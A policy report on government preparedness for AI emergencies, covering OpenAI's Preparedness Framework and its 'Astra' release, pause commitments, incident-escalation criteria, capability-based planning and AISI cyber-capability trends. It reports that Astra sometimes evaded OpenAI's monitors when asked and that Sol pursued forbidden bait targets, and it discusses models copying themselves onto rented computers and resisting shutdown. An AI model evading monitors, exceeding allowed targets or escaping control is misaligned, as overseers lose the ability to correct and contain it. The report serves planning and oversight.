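The framework also doesn't set a number for when safeguards are sufficient. In tests where attackers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI has other protections behind the refusals, but the framework doesn't establish whether 91.5% is enough. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the 2025 version for leaving unclear what level of assurance would suffice against misuse. It also called the Critical threshold for cyberattacks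 extremely high.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can, and it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to try. OpenAI was relying on those monitors as a safeguard, but it judged the model safe enough to release, partly because Astra behaved better in other tests. For instance, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials that OpenAI had set up as bait, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. Someone else could have looked at the same results and asked for another month before the release.

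The framework gives that judge no role. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The company can consult outside experts when it chooses. It did announce on 7 August that it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra.

OpenAI was also changing the rules while it applied them. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 18 August, with Astra already under suspicion, it was still rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The company says it wants to extend the existing approach into a broader one. Even so, a company that rewrites a threshold as its own model reaches it will struggle to convince others that the result is impartial.

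The threshold still gave OpenAI's staff a reason to stop work that they might otherwise have continued, and it led the company to tell the public about a danger weeks before it had to. When OpenAI released Astra, it limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers so that defenders could use them first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported this plan two days earlier. But a government that waited for the formal declaration would have had two days to prepare before the release, compared with 27 if it had acted on the August announcement.

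### Promises that depend on competitors

A company that stops work under an if-then commitment bears the losses alone while its competitors carry on. Developers' policies allow for this problem. OpenAI, for example, may lower its own requirements if it can confirm that a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

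Anthropic went further in February 2026. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company made the change to avoid slowing its development, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, any slowdown under the new policy also depends on competitors taking measures that Anthropic can verify.

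The argument for this is reasonable. If one careful company pauses and the others don't, less careful companies will still build the most dangerous models. Mengesha and colleagues add that a firm with duties to its shareholders can't bear the cost of a pause by itself. A conditional promise could work better than an unconditional one if every developer promised to pause when the others did and somebody could check, but nobody currently has that job. An official who had counted on Anthropic to pause now also has to predict what its competitors will do, which makes the promise much less useful to her.

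Even when a developer keeps its word, its threshold triggers only its own measures. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, for example, no hospital or power company had to do anything. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has specified the government's part, which is to receive the information, verify the finding, respond to it and compel action where necessary.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry to fill this gap. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to them. Each plan would state the threshold for acting, the action and the resources behind it. The registry's staff could then find places where two organisations were each waiting for the other. Companies might also put up a bond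 and lose it if they failed to act. Nobody has tried this for AI, and companies have reason to resist, since a vague plan leaves them more room to bargain with regulators. But even without the bonds, a power company could learn from the filings what OpenAI would tell it and when.

### The dispute over tripwires

Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires", triggers that set off a response automatically, and would instead use indicators to guide regular assessments. AI models have passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, yet no single achievement changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their significance when a model crosses them. The right response may also depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

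The Astra case supports some of this. OpenAI had years to refine its definition and still had to decide what "many" systems meant. The exams are weaker evidence. Nobody had agreed to do anything if a model passed a bar exam, so it is not surprising that nothing happened when one did. In the Astra case, an agreement was already in place, and OpenAI stopped some of its work within about a day.

Vague thresholds can also undermine cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which players pay into a common fund to prevent a disaster. When they don't know how much money is needed, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed, because each expects the others to hold back. By agreeing on a trigger, developers and governments can learn what the others intend to do, even if they still don't know where the real danger begins.

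False alarms are the best argument against agreeing on triggers in advance. A false alarm damages credibility, and Mengesha warns that it creates pressure to relax the standard. An agency that responds to a flood warning learns within a week whether it was wrong, but if it responds to a warning about an AI model, it may never find out, because the precautions may have prevented the harm.

In the same report, Sarma and colleagues recommend milder triggers, which would make planners reconsider their assumptions. One is when AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, and another is when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The second would be difficult to use, because the companies hold the best data on how much of their research AI does and have an interest in emphasising AI's share.

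An official can combine the two approaches with a trigger that requires a decision but doesn't fix its outcome. For example, once a model crosses the threshold, the minister could have ten days to release the money or publish her reasons for refusing. This would stop her from putting off the decision while still letting her take account of circumstances nobody foresaw.

### When one government should alert others

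AI incidents can cross borders, so governments also need to agree on when to alert each other. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for this, borrowing from rules for epidemics, banking and nuclear accidents. Officials would apply them in order, first asking whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it falls outside the agreed scope, as a military one might. They would alert other governments straight away to three kinds of event, even if nobody had been harmed yet: an AI model helping someone with a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's parameters, and a developer losing control of a model. For anything else, they would look for a pattern of related incidents, judge how severe the harm was, and ask whether it was spreading across borders or could be reversed. Finally, they would check whether a near miss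 had exposed a weakness that other countries share.

The researchers tested the criteria on ten incidents. Five warranted international coordination, including a cyber-espionage campaign in which Chinese-linked attackers used Anthropic's coding tool. Two warranted only an alert, and three warranted no response. One of those three, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, failed the first question because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

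They also used the exercise to look for faults in existing laws, such as the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on frontier models:

| Fault | Example | How another field avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials wait for confirmed harm | Under SB 53, the theft of a model's parameters counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage | Countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization |
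| They judge each incident alone | Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented | EU rules make financial firms add up computer failures with the same cause |
| The law uses terms that nobody can measure | The AI Act refers to breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | The same financial rules use figures, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption |
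| Officials look for single events when the harm is continuous | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Financial firms track fraud losses and act when they exceed a set level |

A precise threshold can still miss serious harm. SB 53 has a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, and Gomez and colleagues point out that a harmful breach affecting 10,000 people could fall below it.

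The test was modest. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. The Grok images and the harm to ChatGPT users both passed the test for severity once the researchers grouped individual cases together. But neither reached the required level in any single category of harm on their scale, so that result also depended on judgement. Their strongest finding is that developers see most of the early signs and have the least reason to report them, which is a good argument for legally requiring them to do so.

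The criteria also apply only to incidents. Astra had caused none by August 2026, so these rules would not have required any government to call another about it. States would need a separate agreement to share warnings about what a model can do.

### What a usable trigger needs

Suppose the official planning to protect hospital networks decides to borrow OpenAI's threshold. She has spent $50 million on preparation, and the treasury agrees to release the remaining $1.95 billion on the day OpenAI declares a model Critical in cybersecurity. This is how the arrangement would do against the things a trigger needs:

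| What a trigger needs | Does this one have it? |
|---|---|
| A condition that different people would judge alike | Only partly, since OpenAI decides by overall judgement |
| A checker who doesn't pay for acting | No. OpenAI tests its own models, and an announcement may delay its product |
| Coverage of every likely source of the danger | No. Another company's model wouldn't count |
| A named action and somebody to take it | Yes |
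| Money and legal powers already in place | Yes, if the treasury's agreement is binding |
| Enough time between the trigger and the harm | No. Astra came out two days after the declaration |
| A tolerable rate of false alarms | Unknown, with only one case so far |
| Fixed rules for changing it or standing down | No. OpenAI can rewrite the threshold when it likes |

She can fix some of these problems herself. She could write the condition into her own agreement with the treasury, so that OpenAI's revisions don't alter it, and apply it to any developer's model. She could accept an announcement that a developer can't rule out the Critical level as meeting the condition, subject to a check by a government laboratory within ten days. If the laboratory can't reach a verdict by then, the money should go out anyway. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms also makes the cautious action the default, so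 that doubt can't delay it. The agreement should also set a yearly date for reviewing the trigger and name the findings that would stop the spending.

Even 27 days is far too short to protect a country's hospitals, so an announcement about a finished model can trigger funding only for quick measures, such as emergency staff. Slower work has to start earlier, based on a forecast. She could ask each developer for the kind of estimate that the EU Code requests, and agree with the treasury to begin once any developer or an independent panel puts the chance of a Critical model arriving before the work is finished above a set level.

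## Working out what a government must be able to do

A trigger achieves little if the government has no useful response ready when it goes off. Britain was in that position in early 2020, when its influenza plan was of little use against COVID-19.

### Britain's influenza plan

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024) concludes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and nobody had ever properly tested it, according to The Doctor's *UK government failed citizens with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* reports that officials virtually abandoned the strategy when the virus arrived. It also reports that they had never held an exercise on mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns, and had not considered a new disease that would reach pandemic scale and require contact tracing as a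 first step.

Choosing the wrong virus was only part of the problem. The government had a separate programme for dangerous infectious diseases, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* finds that officials gave too little thought to whether any part of it could help control a pandemic. An official whose job covered pandemic preparedness told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or tracing with her. Public Health England, the agency then responsible, had nine specialist teams supporting its preparedness work, including one for training and one for mathematical modelling, but even together they did not provide a standing ability to respond at scale.

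British planners prepared for the disease they considered most likely, which was influenza. If they had also listed the jobs that different epidemics would require, contact tracing would probably have appeared many times, and somebody might have noticed that Britain couldn't do it on a large scale. They could have done this while keeping influenza at the top of the risk register.

### How Britain ranks its risks

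The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it, most recently as the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). For each risk, a department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. It then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen the maximum score for impact and a 4 for likelihood, meaning a chance of 5–25%.

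Those chances cover five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for attacks, because attackers' plans and abilities change faster. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the older rule, which set a two-year limit for all emerging risks. Even five years is short for defences that take a long time to build, and a commentator in Professional Security's *What experts say about risks* would prefer ten, since hospitals and flood defences take years to plan and deliver.

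Officials also leave out most risks below the cut-off of 1 in 100,000 a year. An older guide to the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, makes an exception for an attack if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and ability to carry it out and that Britain is vulnerable. (The guide gives the cut-off as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too low.) Officials may also leave out a risk if they have too little evidence to assess it.

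Mengesha and colleagues argue that rules like these exclude the novel, uncertain dangers that AI may bring. The 1 in 100,000 floor seems to be the smallest obstacle. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey counts $100 billion of losses as a catastrophe and isn't limited to Britain, so the figures for a British register would be lower. But even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of human extinction by 2100, if spread evenly across the years, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the floor.

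The time limit and the evidence rule are more serious obstacles. If experts expect AI-enabled attacks to become catastrophic in 2031, an official applying a two-year limit in 2026 has no reason to list them, even if the defence would take five years to build. There are no past cases of a catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate its likelihood, so a department could easily decide that it lacks the evidence to list it.

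The government also classes AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Officials assess chronic risks separately, in the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), rather than scoring them alongside floods and terrorist attacks. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next public register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He replied that the science department's own AI risk register included them, but did not promise to add them to the national one (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The guide published five months later still describes AI as a chronic risk.

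Planning for the consequences that different risks share is reasonable, but it leaves out some of what a government must be able to do about AI. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* takes this approach, presenting the listed risks as a representative sample that departments can use for planning. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or an AI-enabled attack cut the power. But a generator won't help anyone find a model that has copied itself onto rented computers, or give a minister the legal power to switch those computers off.

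### Testing what the government can already do

Britain also has a process that starts from the response, the National Capabilities Assessment, in which officials judge how prepared the government is for the worst cases in its planning assumptions. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that the 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated team to challenge the results. The detailed findings are internal.

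Mengesha and colleagues consider this assessment the only working way for Britain to prepare for a sudden AI emergency. But it can only test the government against the worst cases in the planning assumptions, so someone would have to add AI emergencies to them. That may become easier because the Cabinet Office is reviewing how it assesses risks, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for each one. It plans to start applying the lessons in 2027.

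The government already has five AI scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), ranging from slower, less disruptive progress than people expect to a take-off with large economic effects. Policymakers can use them to test whether a policy would work in different futures. But each scenario describes a whole world, so an official would still have to work out which emergencies could happen in it and what she would need to do about them.

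### From scenarios to capabilities

Governments can use capability-based planning to work out what they must be able to do. Planners describe a range of emergencies, list the jobs each one would require, and decide which jobs to prepare for first. The US government used this approach for its Target Capabilities List of 2007, which it derived from 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve of the 15 involved terrorism, so the list gave more weight to what a government needs after a terrorist attack. Mengesha and colleagues add that the scenarios stayed the same long after the threats had changed.

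To avoid hand-picking scenarios, they chose three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes, for each of four kinds of emergency:

| Kind of emergency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated in a few places? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Power concentration | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
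| AI-assisted biological attack or accident | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority? Is access concentrated? |
| AI-enabled cyberattack or accident | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is access concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each. For example, if someone intends a cyber emergency, AI is widely available and humans approve each step, the scenario might involve thousands of criminals directing AI hacking tools. If nobody intends the emergency, access is concentrated and there is no human approval, it might involve a single company's AI agents breaking into another firm during a test. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers chose the most severe. They ended up with 28 scenarios, although 29 appear in one of their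 figures.

Each of the 65 capabilities combines an action with a target, such as "cut off" with "deployed models". This format rules out aims like "be resilient", which nobody could test in an exercise. The list describes what a response would need, not what any particular government has.

A rater then takes one capability and one scenario and answers five questions:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability? If it doesn't, the rater stops here.
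- Deployable: could a competent government put it together in time, without having prepared it specially?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because there is no realistic substitute?
- Effectiveness, from 1 to 3: how much would it change the outcome? A 1 means no visible difference, and a 3 means it would change the course of the crisis.
- Externalities, from 1 to 3: what harm would using it do? A 1 means only money and effort, while a 3 means harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger.

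The answers depend on when the government acts. Cutting off a data centre is more useful before a model has copied itself elsewhere than afterwards. Raters therefore judge most of these questions at the earliest point when three conditions hold: the need exists, a government acting in good faith would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They also give their reasons before their score, which makes it easier to see why two raters disagree.

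Each scenario also has a severity, from 1 for a national emergency to 3 for an existential one. Mengesha and colleagues count the scenarios in which a capability meets every condition of a chosen rule, rather than adding all these numbers together. The "no-regret" rule requires the capability to be applicable, with an effectiveness of at least 2 and externalities of no more than 2. The "worst-case" rule requires it to be necessary, with an effectiveness of at least 2, in a scenario with a severity of 3. A similar "insurance" rule also counts scenarios with a severity of 2.

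### A worked matrix

Suppose the official compares three capabilities in four scenarios. In the invented ratings below, E is effectiveness, X is externalities and N marks a capability as necessary. A dash means the capability isn't applicable.

| Capability | A model copies itself onto rented computers (severity 3) | An army faction uses AI to seize power (severity 3) | Extremists use an open-weight model to make a virus (severity 2) | Criminals shut down hospital networks (severity 1) |
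|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one agency in charge | E2, X1, N | E1, X3 | E2, X1, N | E2, X1 |
| Cut off computing power | E3, X2, N | E2, X2, N | E1, X2 | E2, X3 |
| Trace DNA orders | – | – | E2, X1, N | – |

Putting one agency in charge is usually cheap and useful, but during a coup it might give the plotters more power. Cutting off computing power could stop an escaped model but would do little about an open-weight model running on an extremist's own machine. It would help against the hospital attack, but it would also disrupt many businesses that the criminals weren't threatening, so it gets a 3 for externalities.

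These are the numbers of scenarios in which each capability passes:

| Capability | No-regret | Worst-case (severity 3 only) | Insurance (severity 2 or 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put one agency in charge | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Cut off computing power | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Trace DNA orders | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

An official who wants something useful in most futures should start by choosing a lead agency, but if she cares only about the worst futures, she should start with the power to cut off computing. Her priorities also depend on the severity cut-off. The worst-case rule gives no weight to tracing DNA orders, although this is necessary in a scenario that could kill millions of people.

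She would then look at the Deployable answers, which none of these rules use. If the government could name a lead agency within hours of an emergency, preparing it in advance would be less urgent than its top score suggests. If the government would need a new law to order a cloud company to switch off its machines, it would have to pass that law before the model escapes.

### What the pilot found

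In the pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. They also tried having language models score the written assessments, but they want those scores checked against expert judgement before anyone relies on them. One complete set of ratings for the full list would cover 1,820 pairings of capability and scenario.

Two capabilities ranked highest under nearly every rule: mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis without severe side effects. Coordination helps in many emergencies but rarely meets that standard. Mobilising institutions met it in about one scenario in 28, while containing deployed AI systems met it in about nine in 28.

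This result may partly come from the wording. Nearly every emergency requires someone to coordinate agencies, so a rule that counts scenarios will favour a broad task over a narrow one. The COVID-19 Inquiry's findings are also a reason not to read the result as a call for more committees, since the Inquiry criticised officials for creating groups, sub-groups and documents instead of concentrating on skills, technology and infrastructure.

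The ratings also suggest that governments can't improvise most of what they would need, since all but one of the 13 capabilities mostly required preparation. The researchers put the gap between what the emergencies demanded and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, compared with 38% for biological emergencies and 36% for cyber ones. This difference seems plausible because most governments already have health and cybersecurity agencies, but few have a team that knows how to recover an escaped model.

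In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary. If that is right, a government that builds half the capabilities may get much less than half the protection. A planner who compares capabilities one at a time could miss this, because each would look nearly worthless until the others were in place.

These are the judgements of a small team about measures that hardly any government has tried. The researchers also assumed a generally competent government, so a country would have to check its own laws, staff and equipment before using the results. They also recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check which AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators they could call on. This more modest suggestion needs less evidence. Both steps take few resources, and in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the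 pandemic, governments built such networks only after the crisis had begun.

### Plans for one kind of emergency

Other researchers have studied a single danger in more depth, most often loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes several of these efforts. Two RAND reports from 2025 deal mainly with the institutions and coordination a response would need. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published a more detailed playbook, also in 2025. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has examined gaps in how the UK government handles the risk and published a report on preparing for AI security incidents. Mengesha and colleagues object that each such plan covers only one kind of emergency.

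Gruetzemacher's own plan shows what the extra depth provides. It separates AI systems that resist human control from accidents in which nothing is resisting, such as many AI agents reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. Different actors would have different jobs in each case:

| Who acts | In an accident | When a system resists |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or data centre | Use automatic kill switches, limits on how fast AI systems make decisions, and points where a person must approve | Monitor the system more closely, isolate it and perhaps use another AI system against it |
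| National government | Order shutdowns across industries, divide networks and control access to computing power | Shut down computing clusters or cloud regions and restrict networks, then power and production as a last resort |
| Governments together | Shut systems down at the same time and separate networks that cross borders | Coordinate their response |

The measures for accidents work like the automatic halts on stock exchanges. Engineers install them in advance, they act without waiting for a human decision, and people can reset them quickly. If one fails, it should leave the AI systems disconnected. Measures against an AI system that resists need deliberate authorisation, from more senior people at each step, and stay in place until someone has verified that the danger is over. Otherwise a copy of the system hidden on home computers could start running again when the networks come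 back.

The plan is weakest on the most drastic decisions. Shutting down power and production would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, so Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence that the threat was real. He admits that nobody may be able to get that confidence quickly, and he leaves methods of detection and verification out of the plan. In the first hours, officials might not know whether a system was resisting them or malfunctioning, so they might not know which column of the table to use.

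He also recommends making society better able to withstand the shutdowns, for instance with more reliable food and medicine supplies and backup power. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one. These measures would also help after a storm or a war.

A plan for a single threat can also fill gaps left by the broader method. Mengesha and colleagues compared existential scenarios with global catastrophes and found that the existential ones added only capabilities for containing AI, by cutting off computing power, the models, their deployment or the infrastructure they use. These capabilities are the core of Gruetzemacher's plan. A government that bought only what helps in the most scenarios might rank them near the bottom and lack them in the emergency where nothing else would work. An official could use the matrix to choose general capabilities and a detailed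 plan to check that she has everything one severe emergency would require.

### Whether the method avoids forecasting

The method lets planners start work without agreeing on when AGI will arrive or how likely an attack is. But someone still has to choose the scenarios, as with a table of regrets, and a rule that counts scenarios gives each one the same weight.

Adding similar scenarios to the worked matrix can reverse the ranking of two capabilities, even though nothing in the world has changed. Under the no-regret rule, cutting off computing power passes in two of the four scenarios and tracing DNA orders passes in one. If the official adds two more virus scenarios with the same ratings as the original, DNA tracing passes in three of the six and cutting off computing power still passes in two. The American list, with its twelve terrorism scenarios, had the same fault.

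Using every combination of three answers makes the choice of scenarios more open but not neutral. One of the loss-of-control questions is whether AI has begun to improve itself repeatedly, so it has done so in half of the combinations. A planner who considers this very unlikely would give those scenarios much less weight. The choice of questions also limits which scenarios the method can produce. Epidemic planners using it before 2020 could have missed the possibility of a virus that spreads without symptoms unless someone had made that one of the questions.

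The researchers concede that the mix of scenarios in their library implicitly weights the priorities. They also made a first attempt to match the library to the British government's five AI futures. Every scenario could happen in at least two of those futures, but most scenarios fit "Take-off" much better than "Slow Burn", in which AI progresses slowly. The priorities therefore depend partly on how fast AI advances, which forecasters disagree about.

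The ratings also depend on predictions. To rate cutting off computing power as effective, a rater has to predict what an escaped model would do next and how quickly a cloud company would obey an order. These predictions are narrower than a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and an exercise could test the one about the cloud company.

Planners can bring forecasts back in as a check. Suppose forecasters think that if one of the four emergencies in the matrix happens, there is a 90% chance it will be the hospital attack, an 8% chance it will be the virus and a 1% chance for each of the others. Under the no-regret rule, putting one agency in charge would score 99%, tracing DNA orders 8% and cutting off computing power 2%. With equal weights, the scores were 75%, 25% and 50%. The lead agency comes first either way, so the official can go ahead with it whatever she thinks of the forecast. The order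 of the other two depends on the probabilities and on how much worse an escaped model would be than an attack on hospitals. She can't settle that order from the matrix, so she has to argue for her choice openly.

The method also doesn't show when to build anything, because Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave timing out. For slow work, such as passing a law that lets ministers cut off computing power, the official would still need a forecast.

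## How much time a forecast gives defenders against cyberattacks

Officials planning cyber defence work that takes a long time have better data than those planning for most other AI dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked the models' cyberattack skills since 2023. Officials can use its results to calculate a rough schedule, though the dates are less certain than they look.

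### How AISI measures progress

AISI gives models self-contained problems in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. It estimates how long each problem would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, much as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the test.

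In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second.

AISI then tested two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did much better than either trend implied. The test includes six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. By May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos was solving all six on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model of its time at cyber tasks, so this comparison overstates how much the best models improved, but a planner relying on either doubling time would still have expected slower progress.

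Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a bigger source of doubt. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of them and used experts' guesses for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps results comparable over time but makes recent models look weaker than they are. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. AISI doesn't know whether Mythos and GPT-5.5 began a faster trend, and it warns against treating the fitted curve as a prediction.

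AISI has since turned to harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and weak defences, and AISI thinks an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos completed it in April 2026. AISI then spent five months building a tougher range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

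The perfect scores are weaker evidence about real networks than they appear. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

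AISI's prediction was still wrong despite those caveats. When AISI made it, it knew about the limits of its range, except for the setup error, and still expected the range to last longer. An official should therefore plan for both the dates the published trend gives and earlier ones.

### The defenders' window

When a frontier model first gains a dangerous ability, its developer can decide who uses the model, monitor them and cut them off. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, anyone can download a copy and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Defenders have the time between these two events to prepare.

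AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The researchers measured the delay by finding earlier closed models that performed about as well as the best open-weight ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the self-contained tasks. On the cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has few ranges. A full attempt at a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model.

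These comparisons were made before any open-weight model matched Mythos, and AISI cautions that they can't show how quickly open models will catch up after so large a jump. The first evidence pointed to a longer delay. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the latest frontier models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, as TechInformed reported, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder.

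Then another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came out. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) judges that it reached Mythos's level, which would put the delay at about five months. Nathan Lambert writes about AI models and says he isn't a cyber expert, so his judgment is weaker evidence than a test by AISI. But in December, Haigh cited a similar delay of four to six months and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

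The NCSC has found attackers using illegal resellers of access to AI models as well as cheap open models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The open-weight delay therefore measures how long an ability takes to reach everyone, and the most determined criminals may have it sooner.

### Working back to a start date

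Suppose the official in charge of protecting hospitals needs nine months to replace their oldest computer systems. If she starts on the day a frontier model gains the ability she fears, she will finish two months late with a seven-month delay and five months late with a four-month delay. To finish on time she has to start before the model exists, which means starting on a forecast:

Latest start = date a frontier model gains the ability + open-weight delay − time the repairs take

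She can use AISI's doubling times to estimate the first date. If the ability she fears corresponds to tasks four times as long as today's models can manage, it is two doublings away:

| When a frontier model gains the ability | Latest start with a 4-month delay | Latest start with a 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| In 16 months (doubling every 8 months) | In 11 months | In 14 months |
| In about 9 months (doubling every 4.7 months) | In about 4 months | In about 7 months |
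| Today | 5 months ago | 2 months ago |

The choice of doubling time moves her start date by about seven months, more than twice as much as the choice of delay does. A jump like the one Mythos made could put her in the last row without warning. She also has to decide what length of task counts as dangerous to a hospital. She can't learn this from AISI's test, since AISI says its results don't show how these skills carry over to well-defended real systems.

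The official should work from a range of dates, as a developer should when it plans its safeguards. Say a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the ability will appear by the end of June 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of December. With a four-month delay, the official must start by the end of July 2028 to have an even chance of finishing in time, and by the end of January to have an 80% chance. Starting six months earlier is worthwhile if it costs little and being late would be very expensive, by the same reasoning as in the cost-loss rule.

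Public announcements come too late for a nine-month programme. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, so a delay of four to seven months would bring a comparable open model between January and April 2027. A hospital that started its programme on 7 August, when OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out the Critical level, would finish in May. One that waited for the Zero Energy result on 1 December would have one to four months before the open model arrived.

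Fortunately she doesn't need nine months for everything. Help Net Security gives the advice that Haigh published alongside the Zero Energy result, and she can sort it by how long each job takes. The durations below are invented, and a real hospital would have to supply its own:

| Job | Time needed | Latest start with a 4-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect services that don't need to be on the internet | 2 weeks | 3½ months after the frontier model appears |
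| Protect administrators' accounts and introduce passkeys, which replace passwords | 3 months | 1 month after |
| Hire and train staff who can repair flaws within hours | 6 months | 2 months before |
| Replace systems that nobody can repair or monitor | 9 months | 5 months before |

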